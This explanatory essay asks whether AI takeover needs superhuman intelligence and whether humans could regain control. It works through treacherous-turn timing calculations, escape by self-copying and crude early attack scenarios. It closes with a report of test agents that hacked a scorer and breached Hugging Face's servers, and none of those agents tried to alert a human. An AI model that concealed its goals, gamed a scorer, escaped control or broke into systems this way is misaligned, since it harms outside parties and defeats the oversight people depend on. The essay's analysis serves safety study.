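# Whether AI takeover requires superhuman intelligence, and whether humans could regain control

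## What counts as takeover, superhuman intelligence and loss of control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power over humanity's future that people did not grant and cannot revoke. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Two claims often accompany the worry: that only an AI far more intelligent than people would attempt a takeover, or succeed in one, and that people could not regain control once a takeover had begun.

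If takeover requires superhuman intelligence, then AI systems no smarter than humans pose no danger of this kind, and people can watch for the approach of much smarter ones. If it does not, the danger begins earlier. If people can regain control after a takeover, a failed defence is a disaster they can repair; otherwise, the safeguards have to work the first time. Research has mostly gone into prevention, and Gruetzemacher (2026) complains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that very little work deals with what to do after an AI system has begun to operate outside human control.

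Both claims concern what a misaligned AI could do if one existed. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. How likely such an AI is, and how training might produce one, are separate questions.

### Takeover, extinction and unauthorised action

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The definition excludes cases where the AIs buy that power from people in deals that the AIs largely honour. It also excludes AIs controlled by a human group, so a coup by generals using obedient AIs would not count.

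If a takeover is defined as something people cannot revoke, it may seem true by definition that they could not regain control. Whether they could is a real question about the period after an AI begins to act against people but before it puts its power beyond their reach. This period starts with the treacherous turn, when an AI that had behaved cooperatively turns against people. If people stop the AI during this period, they have stopped an attempted takeover.

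People may survive a takeover. Redwood Research guesses that about half of those alive would die, on average, and that humans would go extinct in about one case in four. An AI that held all power and cared nothing for people would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping them alive would take very little, perhaps a delay of less than a month and well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. Such a preference would not prevent killing during the takeover itself. Weaker AIs are the greater worry here because they would find it harder to secure power without mass deaths. Redwood Research acknowledges that all these figures are guesses. It puts the chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, while a commenter who accepts the structure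 of the argument puts it at no more than 10–15%.

Mass death is also possible without takeover. An AI might release a pandemic that brought down governments and, with them, the power stations it ran on, leaving neither humans nor the AI in charge. Redwood Research counts failed takeover attempts among the things that could kill many people.

Unauthorised action, in which an AI does something that nobody permitted, is far less serious than takeover or loss of control. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion was serious, but it gave the agents no lasting power over anyone.

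### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI means an AI that is about as able as a skilled person across most intellectual work. This refers to a single copy, because whoever has the software can run many copies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

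Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot, but it need not be faster than people at the work they already do. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, he thought each form could eventually give rise to the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but could eventually achieve the same things.

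Suppose a company runs a million copies of a human-level AI, each at ten times human speed. In a year they do roughly as much thinking as one person would in ten million years. If they search a million programs for security flaws, they may outdo any organisation on Earth, because each copy can take a different program. But if they work on a proof in which every step depends on the one before, most of the copies have nothing to do. They would finish it ten times sooner than one human mathematician, and may never finish it if it needs an idea beyond any human mathematician. The system is therefore more capable than "human-level" suggests when the copies can divide the work, but "superintelligence" overstates its ability on a proof like this.

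People disagree about how much is gained by adding more minds. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed poor organisation and concluded that extra minds add almost nothing until someone organises them better. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The explanation matters for AI because copies of one program might avoid the problems of human institutions but would face the same hard scientific problems.

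Real systems also fit these labels badly because their abilities are so uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, but on longer tasks they lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. By late 2026 the half-hour figure is out of date. The length of task that agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face lasted for days. One such episode does not show that agents are dependable on long tasks, but it is evidence against any firm assurance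 that they cannot sustain an operation of that length. An AI may therefore surpass human experts at one skill a takeover would need while lacking another that a competent clerk has, so calling it simply "superhuman" or "not superhuman" would leave out this unevenness.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Takeover depends on power, and intelligence is only one source of power. Bostrom calls the power needed for takeover a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, as superiority sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being across the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI with only a major strategic advantage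 could cause such a catastrophe without being able to take over the world.

Neither definition mentions intelligence. Sotala gives the example of a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. He uses the term "crucial capabilities" for abilities, such as cyberattack or persuasion, that might give an AI a major or decisive advantage even if it lacks general superintelligence.

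Advantage also depends on the opponent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, how skilled an AI must be with biological weapons before it poses a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against them. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler perhaps has to be safe from every attack that others can mount now or later, while a destroyer has to succeed only once. Evidence that an AI could do enormous harm is therefore weaker evidence that it could take over.

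### Loss of control

Laws and official reports more often use the term "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues apply it to cases where nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers both recoverable and unrecoverable cases. If people got rid of an AI by shutting down a continent's data centres for a month, at ruinous expense, they would have lost control and regained it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which blurred the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable cases. Under either wording, predicting loss of control does not imply that people will be unable to recover.

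The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "loss of control" more broadly. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it applies the term to risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, regardless of how hard recovery would be. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, compared existing definitions and found that some include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. Defining the term to require superintelligence settles, without argument, whether loss of control requires it. Apollo Research instead proposes a scale with three grades: "Deviation", "Bounded" loss of control and "Strict" loss of control.

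The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledged that even a permanent loss of control need not be a catastrophe. For example, an AI might copy itself between neglected servers faster than anyone could delete it, but do little else. People would never get rid of it, but they would not be ruled by it either. Permanent loss of control is a takeover only if the AI also holds power over humanity's future.

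Gruetzemacher builds on the 2026 definition by treating its two halves as different practical problems. Where recovery is extremely costly, people need a plan for halting the AI and then removing the threat. Where recovery is impossible, only preparation beforehand can help. He says the impossible cases will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, but will very likely lock people indefinitely into a future that falls short of the ideal, anywhere from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. He also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines human authority, from accidental loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI too heavily or automated systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. The argument about hostile takeover concerns the adversarial kind.

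### Four questions in place of two claims

The claim that takeover requires superhuman intelligence runs together three questions about ability, and the claim about recovery adds a fourth:

1. What ability would an AI need to attempt takeover?
2. What ability would it need to succeed?
3. What ability would it need to hold power without human help?
4. Could people reverse what it had done?

These questions can have different answers. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", a scenario that Sotala sketches, many developers build misaligned AIs that are not yet enormously capable. Several of these AIs calculate that a more capable rival may act first, so they attack people immediately, despite poor odds, because waiting looks worse. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In this scenario, AIs without superhuman intelligence attempt takeover, none succeeds, and people regain control.

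In another of his scenarios, an AI gains effective control while still depending on people. It advises a large company on strategy, and its advice makes the company so powerful that society can no longer stop it. The AI also writes code that secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. But it acts through the company's staff, and would lose its power if they all stopped working. Running a company through its employees is poor evidence that the AI could rule without people. For that it would have to be self-sufficient, meaning that AI and machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

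There is also no fixed level of intelligence at which takeover becomes possible. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could matter, including planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-copying, and report that experts do not agree on which combination or level would be enough. They also stress the deployment setting, meaning how critical the surrounding systems are and what resources and permissions the AI has. An AI with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. A less able AI could therefore be more dangerous than a more able one if it held a more trusted position.

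Whether people could reverse a takeover attempt depends on their preparations as well as on the AI. Gruetzemacher argues that measures such as human-held physical shutdown controls on energy infrastructure could, in some cases, make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible. One can therefore consistently believe that only a superintelligence could win and that people could still undo its early gains if they kept control of the power supply. A large number of human-level AIs could also, on another consistent view, pass the point of no return because by the time anyone noticed, people would depend for food on the computers they needed to switch off.

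## Whether only a much smarter AI would attempt takeover

The claim that only a far more intelligent AI would attempt takeover rests on an argument about timing. It concerns a misaligned AI that is not yet strong enough to win, and it runs as follows:

1. The AI has a goal that power over the world would help it achieve.
2. If it attempted takeover and failed, people would shut it down or retrain it, and it would never achieve the goal.
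3. It can foresee this.
4. Its chance of success improves with time.
5. It therefore cooperates until victory is almost certain, and by then it is far more able than people.

An AI can have a goal, in the sense used here, without having feelings. It only has to compare plans by their likely results and carry out the best one. The goal does not have to concern people either. *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, an essay from PauseAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, gives the example of an AI with the task of calculating pi. More computers would always let it calculate more digits, so it would have a use for every computer in the world, and it would do better if nobody could interfere. Very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying in operation, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

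In Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour keeps it in operation, and people take its record as a reason to trust it. It turns on them once it is strong enough to win. As Sotala summarises the thinking, an AI that could reach a decisive strategic advantage by waiting seems to have no reason to act sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, sets a higher threshold for when an AI would attempt takeover. In a March 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he described a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would persuade its programmers that it was friendly, hide its real thoughts from them, and give no sign of its true goals until it was nearly certain to win once it struck openly. Caplan agreed with this description, although he rejected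 Yudkowsky's view that AIs might gain ability very rapidly and saw little reason to worry. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that even in a slow-motion catastrophe, the AI would fully conceal its hostile actions.

### How strong Yampolskiy's claim is

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in a 2025 paper, "Strategic Patience", that a superintelligence could wait before acting against humans. He makes the same case for general readers in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, where he imagines an advanced AI that spends years or decades gathering resources and winning trust. It becomes part of power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and supply chains, and people hand over control because the results are convenient. It also gradually shifts policy. By the time it acts openly, people depend on it so heavily that they can barely resist.

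He gives two reasons an AI might be so patient. Software does not age, so an AI may lose little by waiting decades. Evolutionary biologists and behavioural economists also often treat the capacity to wait for a larger reward as a mark of intelligence.

Neither reason implies that an AI must reach some minimum ability before it would attempt takeover. Even if more intelligent agents tend to wait longer, a less intelligent AI might attempt takeover because it was less patient. An AI that never ages may also have limited time, since its owner can delete it. Yampolskiy himself writes only that an AI "could" wait, and that swift takeovers "remain plausible".

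He was just as cautious in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He said that an AI that had just become able to escape control might still be a "young, weak super intelligence", and that in a decade it could have far more resources and backup copies of itself. It was therefore not obvious to him that such an AI would strike as soon as it could. His argument is about superintelligence and leaves open what weaker systems would do.

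His more recent statements point away from any minimum level of intelligence. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) on 1 September 2026, he said that once people had built a superintelligence it was "a question of time before it decides to do something with us", but also that safety tests find existing models lying, cheating and trying to escape. He compared the treacherous turn to an employee who steals data or a spouse who cheats. People have never been able to rule out such betrayals, he said, but humans are roughly equal in power, so a group can control one person, whereas it could not control a superintelligence. High intelligence makes the betrayal hard to stop, but even a person of ordinary intelligence may commit one. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said AI stops being safe at "human level and beyond".

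Yampolskiy therefore does not claim that only a superintelligence would attempt a takeover. Anyone defending that claim has to derive it from the timing argument.

### The timing decision in numbers

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth 0. If it acts now, its chance of success is 0.1. If it waits, its chance will rise to 0.9, but only if it is still running by then, with the same goals, and no other AI has taken over first. Call the probability of this *s*. Acting now is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.9 × *s*. The AI does better to act now when

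0.1 > 0.9*s*, which means when *s* is below about 0.11.

An AI with even a one-in-five chance of lasting until the later date should wait, because waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 chance of success. The argument is persuasive because, on these figures, waiting is better unless the AI's position is very insecure.

The result changes if the AI is already strong. If its chance of success is 0.9 today and waiting would raise it to 0.99, it should wait only if *s* is above 0.91, because it has little to gain from delay and a great deal to lose. Yudkowsky's condition of near certainty is therefore demanding, since an AI would wait for the last few percentage points only if almost nothing could go wrong for it in the meantime.

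PauseAI, unlike Yampolskiy, infers that a rational superintelligence would attempt takeover as soon as it was capable of it. An AI that controls the world can prevent any other AI from taking over, so only one can ever succeed. The same calculation explains both conclusions. Yampolskiy's patient AI has a high *s* because it has no serious competitor, whereas in PauseAI's account a competitor could appear at any time, so *s* falls with every month of delay. The disagreement is about competition rather than intelligence, since both accounts concern a superintelligence.

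Besides attempting takeover now or later, the AI could decide never to attempt it. Let *c* be the value to the AI of complying permanently, on the same scale. If *c* is 0.3, compliance gives the AI three tenths of what it would gain by ruling the world. The AI prefers to comply when *c* is larger than both 0.1 and 0.9*s*.

| *s* | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better time for an attempt | The AI complies if *c* is above |
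|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | Later | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Later | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | Later | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.045 | Now | 0.1 |

An insecure AI is more likely to act early, but it also takes less to make compliance its best option. Because success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the value of each plan equals the probability that the AI takes over. When *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, that probability falls from 0.45 to 0.1. Replacing AIs often therefore makes takeover less likely, although the attempt comes sooner and could kill a great many people even if it fails.

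*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a forum post, describes an AI that would rather comply than attempt takeover. The AI runs one paperclip factory and knows that its engineers will shut it down at the end of the year. Even so, if takeover looks unlikely to succeed and failure would mean something like death, its best plan may be to spend the year making 100,000 paperclips. In the terms used here, *s* is zero, so waiting is worthless, but the AI still has no reason to act now if *c* is above 0.1.

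This treats the choice as final, but in practice the AI could choose again. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and the AI decides to comply. If it is still running years later, when its chance of success has reached 0.9, an attempt will look three times as good as compliance. Until then, nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it had accepted its position or was waiting. Yampolskiy argued similarly on the Lex Fridman Podcast that tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but can't establish that it is safe, because the system may know that people are testing it and may change its behaviour later.

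### What a failed attempt would cost

The calculation gives failure a value of zero, which is reasonable for a single AI running on one company's computers. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that defeating such an AI can be as easy as deleting its files, which is far easier than killing a person. An AI that can copy itself is much harder to get rid of.

Copying files does not take great intelligence, and if some copies survived a failed attempt, the AI could try again. Suppose this makes failure worth 0.2. Acting now is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Waiting is worth 0.92*s*, assuming the AI gets nothing if it does not last until the later date. The AI should therefore act early whenever *s* is below about 0.30, up from 0.11 before. An AI that can survive a defeat has much less reason to wait until it is certain of success.

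An AI's reasons to hide its hostility also depend on how people would react. Yampolskiy told the podcast that AI accidents work like vaccines. Twelve people die, everyone else is still here, and developers carry on with less fear than before. In The Great Simplification he complained that companies release models even after they fail safety tests. If he is right, small acts of defiance may have few consequences for an AI, which gives it less reason to conceal them. A defender of the timing argument can reply that an open bid for world power would bring a far harsher response than a bad test result. That seems correct, but it supports the argument only for open bids, because it gives no reason to expect an AI to avoid small hostile steps that it thinks people will tolerate.

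### Rivals, replacement and retraining

An AI has the least reason to wait when it has competitors. Sotala considers two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage with enough preparation. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. The desperate AIs in his scenario reason this way and attack at once.

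An AI under moderate pressure might wait for a while, but not until its chance of success peaks. Suppose that chance starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 a year, reaching 0.9 after eight years, and that each year there is a fixed probability that the AI stays in operation with its goals intact and no rival wins. If that probability is 90%, the AI should wait the full eight years. If it is 70%, the AI should strike after two years, when its chance of success is only 0.3. If it is below 50%, the AI should strike at once. Small changes in an AI's security can therefore greatly change the chance of success at which it attempts takeover. Sotala puts the level of capability at which an AI would stop cooperating anywhere from "very low to very high", depending on its goals and assets.

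The speed of progress has a similar effect. If the same AI could raise its chance of victory from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight months, it should wait all eight months, even with a 70% probability of lasting a year. This is awkward for Caplan, who accepted that a misaligned AI would hide until it was nearly certain of victory but expected AI to improve slowly. Slow improvement leaves more years in which something can go wrong, which gives the AI more reason to act before victory is certain.

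An AI that waits to attempt takeover risks being replaced, which is a more ordinary threat than a rival. An AI company may release a new model within months and retire the old one. The AI that people face in five years may well be more able than today's, but it will probably be a different AI. A model that does not learn after its training gains nothing from this progress unless its successor has the same goals and can carry on pursuing them. If the successor's goals differ, replacement is as bad for the old model as defeat. Retraining can do the same damage without replacing the model, because an AI that cooperates in order to wait must also cooperate with training, which may change the goals it was waiting to pursue.

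Yampolskiy would answer that the AI can use the time to strengthen its position. The podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to him that an AI would need one or two decades to gain enough trust to run power systems, governments and economies. Yampolskiy replied that software already controls nuclear power stations and airlines, that people adopt new systems very quickly, and that they would demand an AI in charge if it gave better results. It could also hack its way in or trick people into giving it access. This supports the premise that an AI's chances improve with time, but only for an AI that stays in use while people come to trust it. People might come to trust a company's product even though the company replaces the model behind it every year.

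An AI that fears replacement also has options short of takeover. It could hide copies of itself, which would raise *s*. Sotala notes that an AI that turns on its makers may want only to act more freely and to be able to defeat takeover attempts by more powerful AIs. Its first hostile act might then be to escape. This helps explain why an insecure AI might not gamble everything on one attack, but it doesn't show that only a far superior AI would turn hostile, because escaping risks discovery and the AI has to take that risk while it is still weak.

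An AI may also have no close rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, report that Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to have a large lead over the others. They add that some researchers expect several AIs to negotiate well and merge into one. Either outcome would remove much of the pressure to act early. But both are predictions, and rivals can be treated as unimportant in the timing argument only if one of them comes true.

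### Turchin's immature AI

In *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, a 2021 profile in proto.life, Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, predicts that a "superintelligent but young, adolescent AI" will try to eliminate humanity. His paper with David Denkenberger is more exact and sets the level lower, describing a "young AI" that is above most humans but below superintelligence, with only slightly more than human ability. This AI has begun to improve itself and is under severe time pressure, because its owners may turn it off and other AIs may overtake it.

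Such an AI would be under more pressure to act once it had escaped. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that people might shut down the internet, cut off electricity worldwide or even use nuclear weapons to stop it. Its owners would probably still have its code, so they could run a second copy and set it to hunt the first. Turchin and Denkenberger also guess that about 100 teams are working on general AI and that all will succeed within two years of one another. If the successes are evenly spread, a new AI would appear about every seven days, which may be too little time for the first AI to gain a decisive advantage.

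The seven-day estimate depends on a guess about the number of teams. With ten serious developers, the same arithmetic gives about ten weeks, which is still far short of the decades in Yampolskiy's account.

An AI in such a hurry would have to use crude methods. Turchin and Denkenberger mention provoking a nuclear war, making a fairly simple biological weapon, or releasing a computer virus that takes over robots. Killing everyone might appeal to it because that would also stop the other teams from finishing their AIs. A more advanced AI that could build its own nanomachines could probably take over without killing anyone. Redwood Research worries more about weaker AIs for much the same reason.

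The same paper contains a good reply to this. An AI that works with its owners has an advantage over one that has run away, because it does not have to spend resources on hiding and fighting. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that it could cooperate until it was a fully developed superintelligence with a large infrastructure, and only then turn on people. An AI may therefore follow Bostrom's pattern if its owners are content with it, but it may not if it expects them to shut it down soon.

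Turchin's early attacker is somewhat more able than most people, but his reasons for attacking early apply equally to a human-level AI, so they don't show that an AI must be even slightly superhuman to attempt takeover. Owners can switch off a human-level AI too, and it has as much to fear from rivals. A weaker AI has worse odds, but it would compare its odds today with those it can expect later, and low odds today may still be the best it will ever have.

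### Mistakes about the odds

In the timing argument, the AI knows its chances of success, but a real AI would have to estimate them and could be badly wrong. If its true chance is 0.1 but it believes the chance is 0.95, it will see little reason to wait.

*How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that many people have tried to take over the world and none has succeeded. This is some evidence that an attempt requires neither superhuman intelligence nor a realistic chance of success. Most people never try, but several of their reasons might not apply to an AI. Many care about other people's freedom, and an AI might not. Others find constant ambition exhausting, but there is no reason to assume an AI would. Fear of failure could restrain both people and AIs, but only if they judge the risk correctly.

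An AI needs much less ability to think of takeover than to carry it out. The post compares this with shopping: a person can imagine buying groceries anywhere on Earth, but can buy them only where there is a shop. Similarly, an AI that plans ahead could see that ruling the world would serve its goal long before it had any means of ruling it. This supports the premise that even a fairly weak AI could foresee the consequences of failure and so hold back. But it also means that there may be a long period in which AIs can form the plan while still being poor at judging whether it would work.

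The more misaligned AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one attempts takeover by mistake. PauseAI stresses that it takes only one instance of a superintelligence to attempt takeover. Likewise, it takes only one weaker AI that misjudges its chances to make a mistaken attempt. Suppose there are 100 misaligned AIs and each has a 2% chance of badly overestimating its odds. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 87%. If all 100 are copies of one model in the same situation, they may all be right or wrong together, in which case the chance stays close to 2%. The most overconfident AI is likely to act first, and it may not be the most capable.

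Better AIs may estimate their chances more accurately, and developers may catch reckless ones in tests and retrain them. But an AI cannot practise taking over the world, so it has little experience to learn its real chances from. Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that a young AI may understand human psychology poorly, which would make people's response hard to predict.

Uncertainty can also make an AI more careful. In an open letter to a future hostile AI, Turchin asks how it can be sure it is not in a simulation where people are testing its benevolence. If half of all apparent opportunities for takeover are tests, an apparent 0.1 chance of success is really 0.05. An AI that expects to get better at recognising tests then has an extra reason to wait, and an AI that doesn't expect this may prefer to comply. Turchin does not rely much on this argument, and according to proto.life, he puts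 the chance of making a powerful and belligerent AI friendly at 1%.

Most takeover attempts by AIs that overrate themselves will fail, because these AIs are weaker than they believe. Such attempts are strong evidence against the claim that only a much smarter AI would attempt takeover, but little evidence about whether a weaker one could succeed.

### Short-term and modest goals

Waiting makes sense only for an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI whose goal ends with today's task gains nothing from having power in ten years, even if it is likely to last that long. It will either do as people wish or take what it needs at once. In 2024 Yampolskiy himself said that the systems of the day had no long-term planning and would lie whenever lying earned them more reward. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 did not wait until they were superintelligent.

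Most short-term goals don't call for control of the world, so a defender of the timing argument can answer that such misbehaviour is not attempted takeover. But the pi example shows that even a simple task can use unlimited resources, and an AI trying to finish it quickly might seize as many as it could. PauseAI adds that somebody may instruct an AI to take over. An AI that follows orders without considering its chances of success could begin at any level of ability, and it could escape its user's control along the way.

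Goals that are easy to satisfy have the opposite effect, because they raise *c*. An AI that wanted only a modest supply of computing power might get nearly all of it by asking, and would then have little reason to attempt takeover at any level of intelligence. This possibility is attractive for people but less secure than it looks.

For the AI with the paperclip factory, making 100,000 paperclips is the better plan only if it values them more than a tenth of what it could make by ruling the world. If every paperclip counts equally and the world's resources would yield a trillion times as many, then *c* is one trillionth. Any better chance of success would justify an attempt, unless waiting offered something better. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* leaves open how many human-level AIs would be motivated by such large future gains. Those that were would take extreme gambles. Turchin and Denkenberger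 describe an AI that threatens humanity with a doomsday weapon, and suggest that the threat could be worthwhile for the AI even if it had to carry it out in 99% of cases.

People could try to raise *c* by offering the AI a bargain. If the AI proposed a bargain itself, it would reveal that it had considered takeover, and its owners might switch it off at once. Neither side could easily check that the other would keep its word. Suppose people promise a reward worth 0.6 and the AI thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they will deliver it. The promise is then worth 0.12, which is just enough to prevent an attempt at odds of 0.1 but not enough to restrain an AI that values waiting at 0.45.

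Yudkowsky considers it practically impossible to verify that a superintelligence would keep a promise once people could no longer threaten it. A bargain has a better chance, at least for a while, with a human-level AI that people can still switch off. So the AIs most open to a deal may be the weaker ones, which are also the least likely to succeed at takeover. Offering deals is therefore a practical way to discourage early attempts, though it does not rule them out.

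The timing argument is sound for an AI that has long-term, ambitious goals, judges its odds well, fears neither rivals nor replacement, and would lose everything if it failed. People should expect no warning from such an AI, and it might well be far smarter than they are when it acted. Other misaligned AIs could attempt takeover at human level, or below it in some respects, though most of those attempts would probably fail. The argument therefore sets no general lower limit on the ability needed to attempt takeover. When an AI would make an attempt depends heavily on conditions that people partly control, such as how long a model stays in service and how many developers are racing to replace it.

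## What AI systems have already done without permission

AI systems well short of superintelligence have already broken into other people's computers, and some noted in their own reasoning that nobody had authorised it. These cases show that an AI can do something serious against people's wishes before it is much smarter than they are. They don't refute the timing argument, which is about attempts at takeover.

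The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two long accounts of it appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second describes the findings of an outside inquiry by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, with help from Redwood Research.

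### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

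From 7 July it started tens of thousands of them. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so the trouble came mostly from agents that had no legitimate way to succeed.

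On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on an internal OpenAI system where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in, bringing the total to about 700. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined quickly. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of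 machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, beginning two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' approach through other parties' systems.

### What the agents were after

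OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as cheating, with the agents looking for solutions to their tasks. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

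The investigators sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason, and 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. The two accounts therefore overlap, although the investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail.

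Some 700 agents attacked a company largely because they wrongly believed a scorer would check how they obtained their answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in what they already had. The timing argument assumes an AI that judges its situation well, but these agents, running on two models, shared the same false belief, so having many copies gave little protection against the error.

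Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the AI did not know it was hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be right.

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But such reluctance rarely changed what the agents did. Across about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This weakens the hope that some copies of a model will report the others.

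### How people regained control

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before it reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
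| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity crashes the internal system, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
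| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents, including the leading coordinators, suddenly stop |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
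| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

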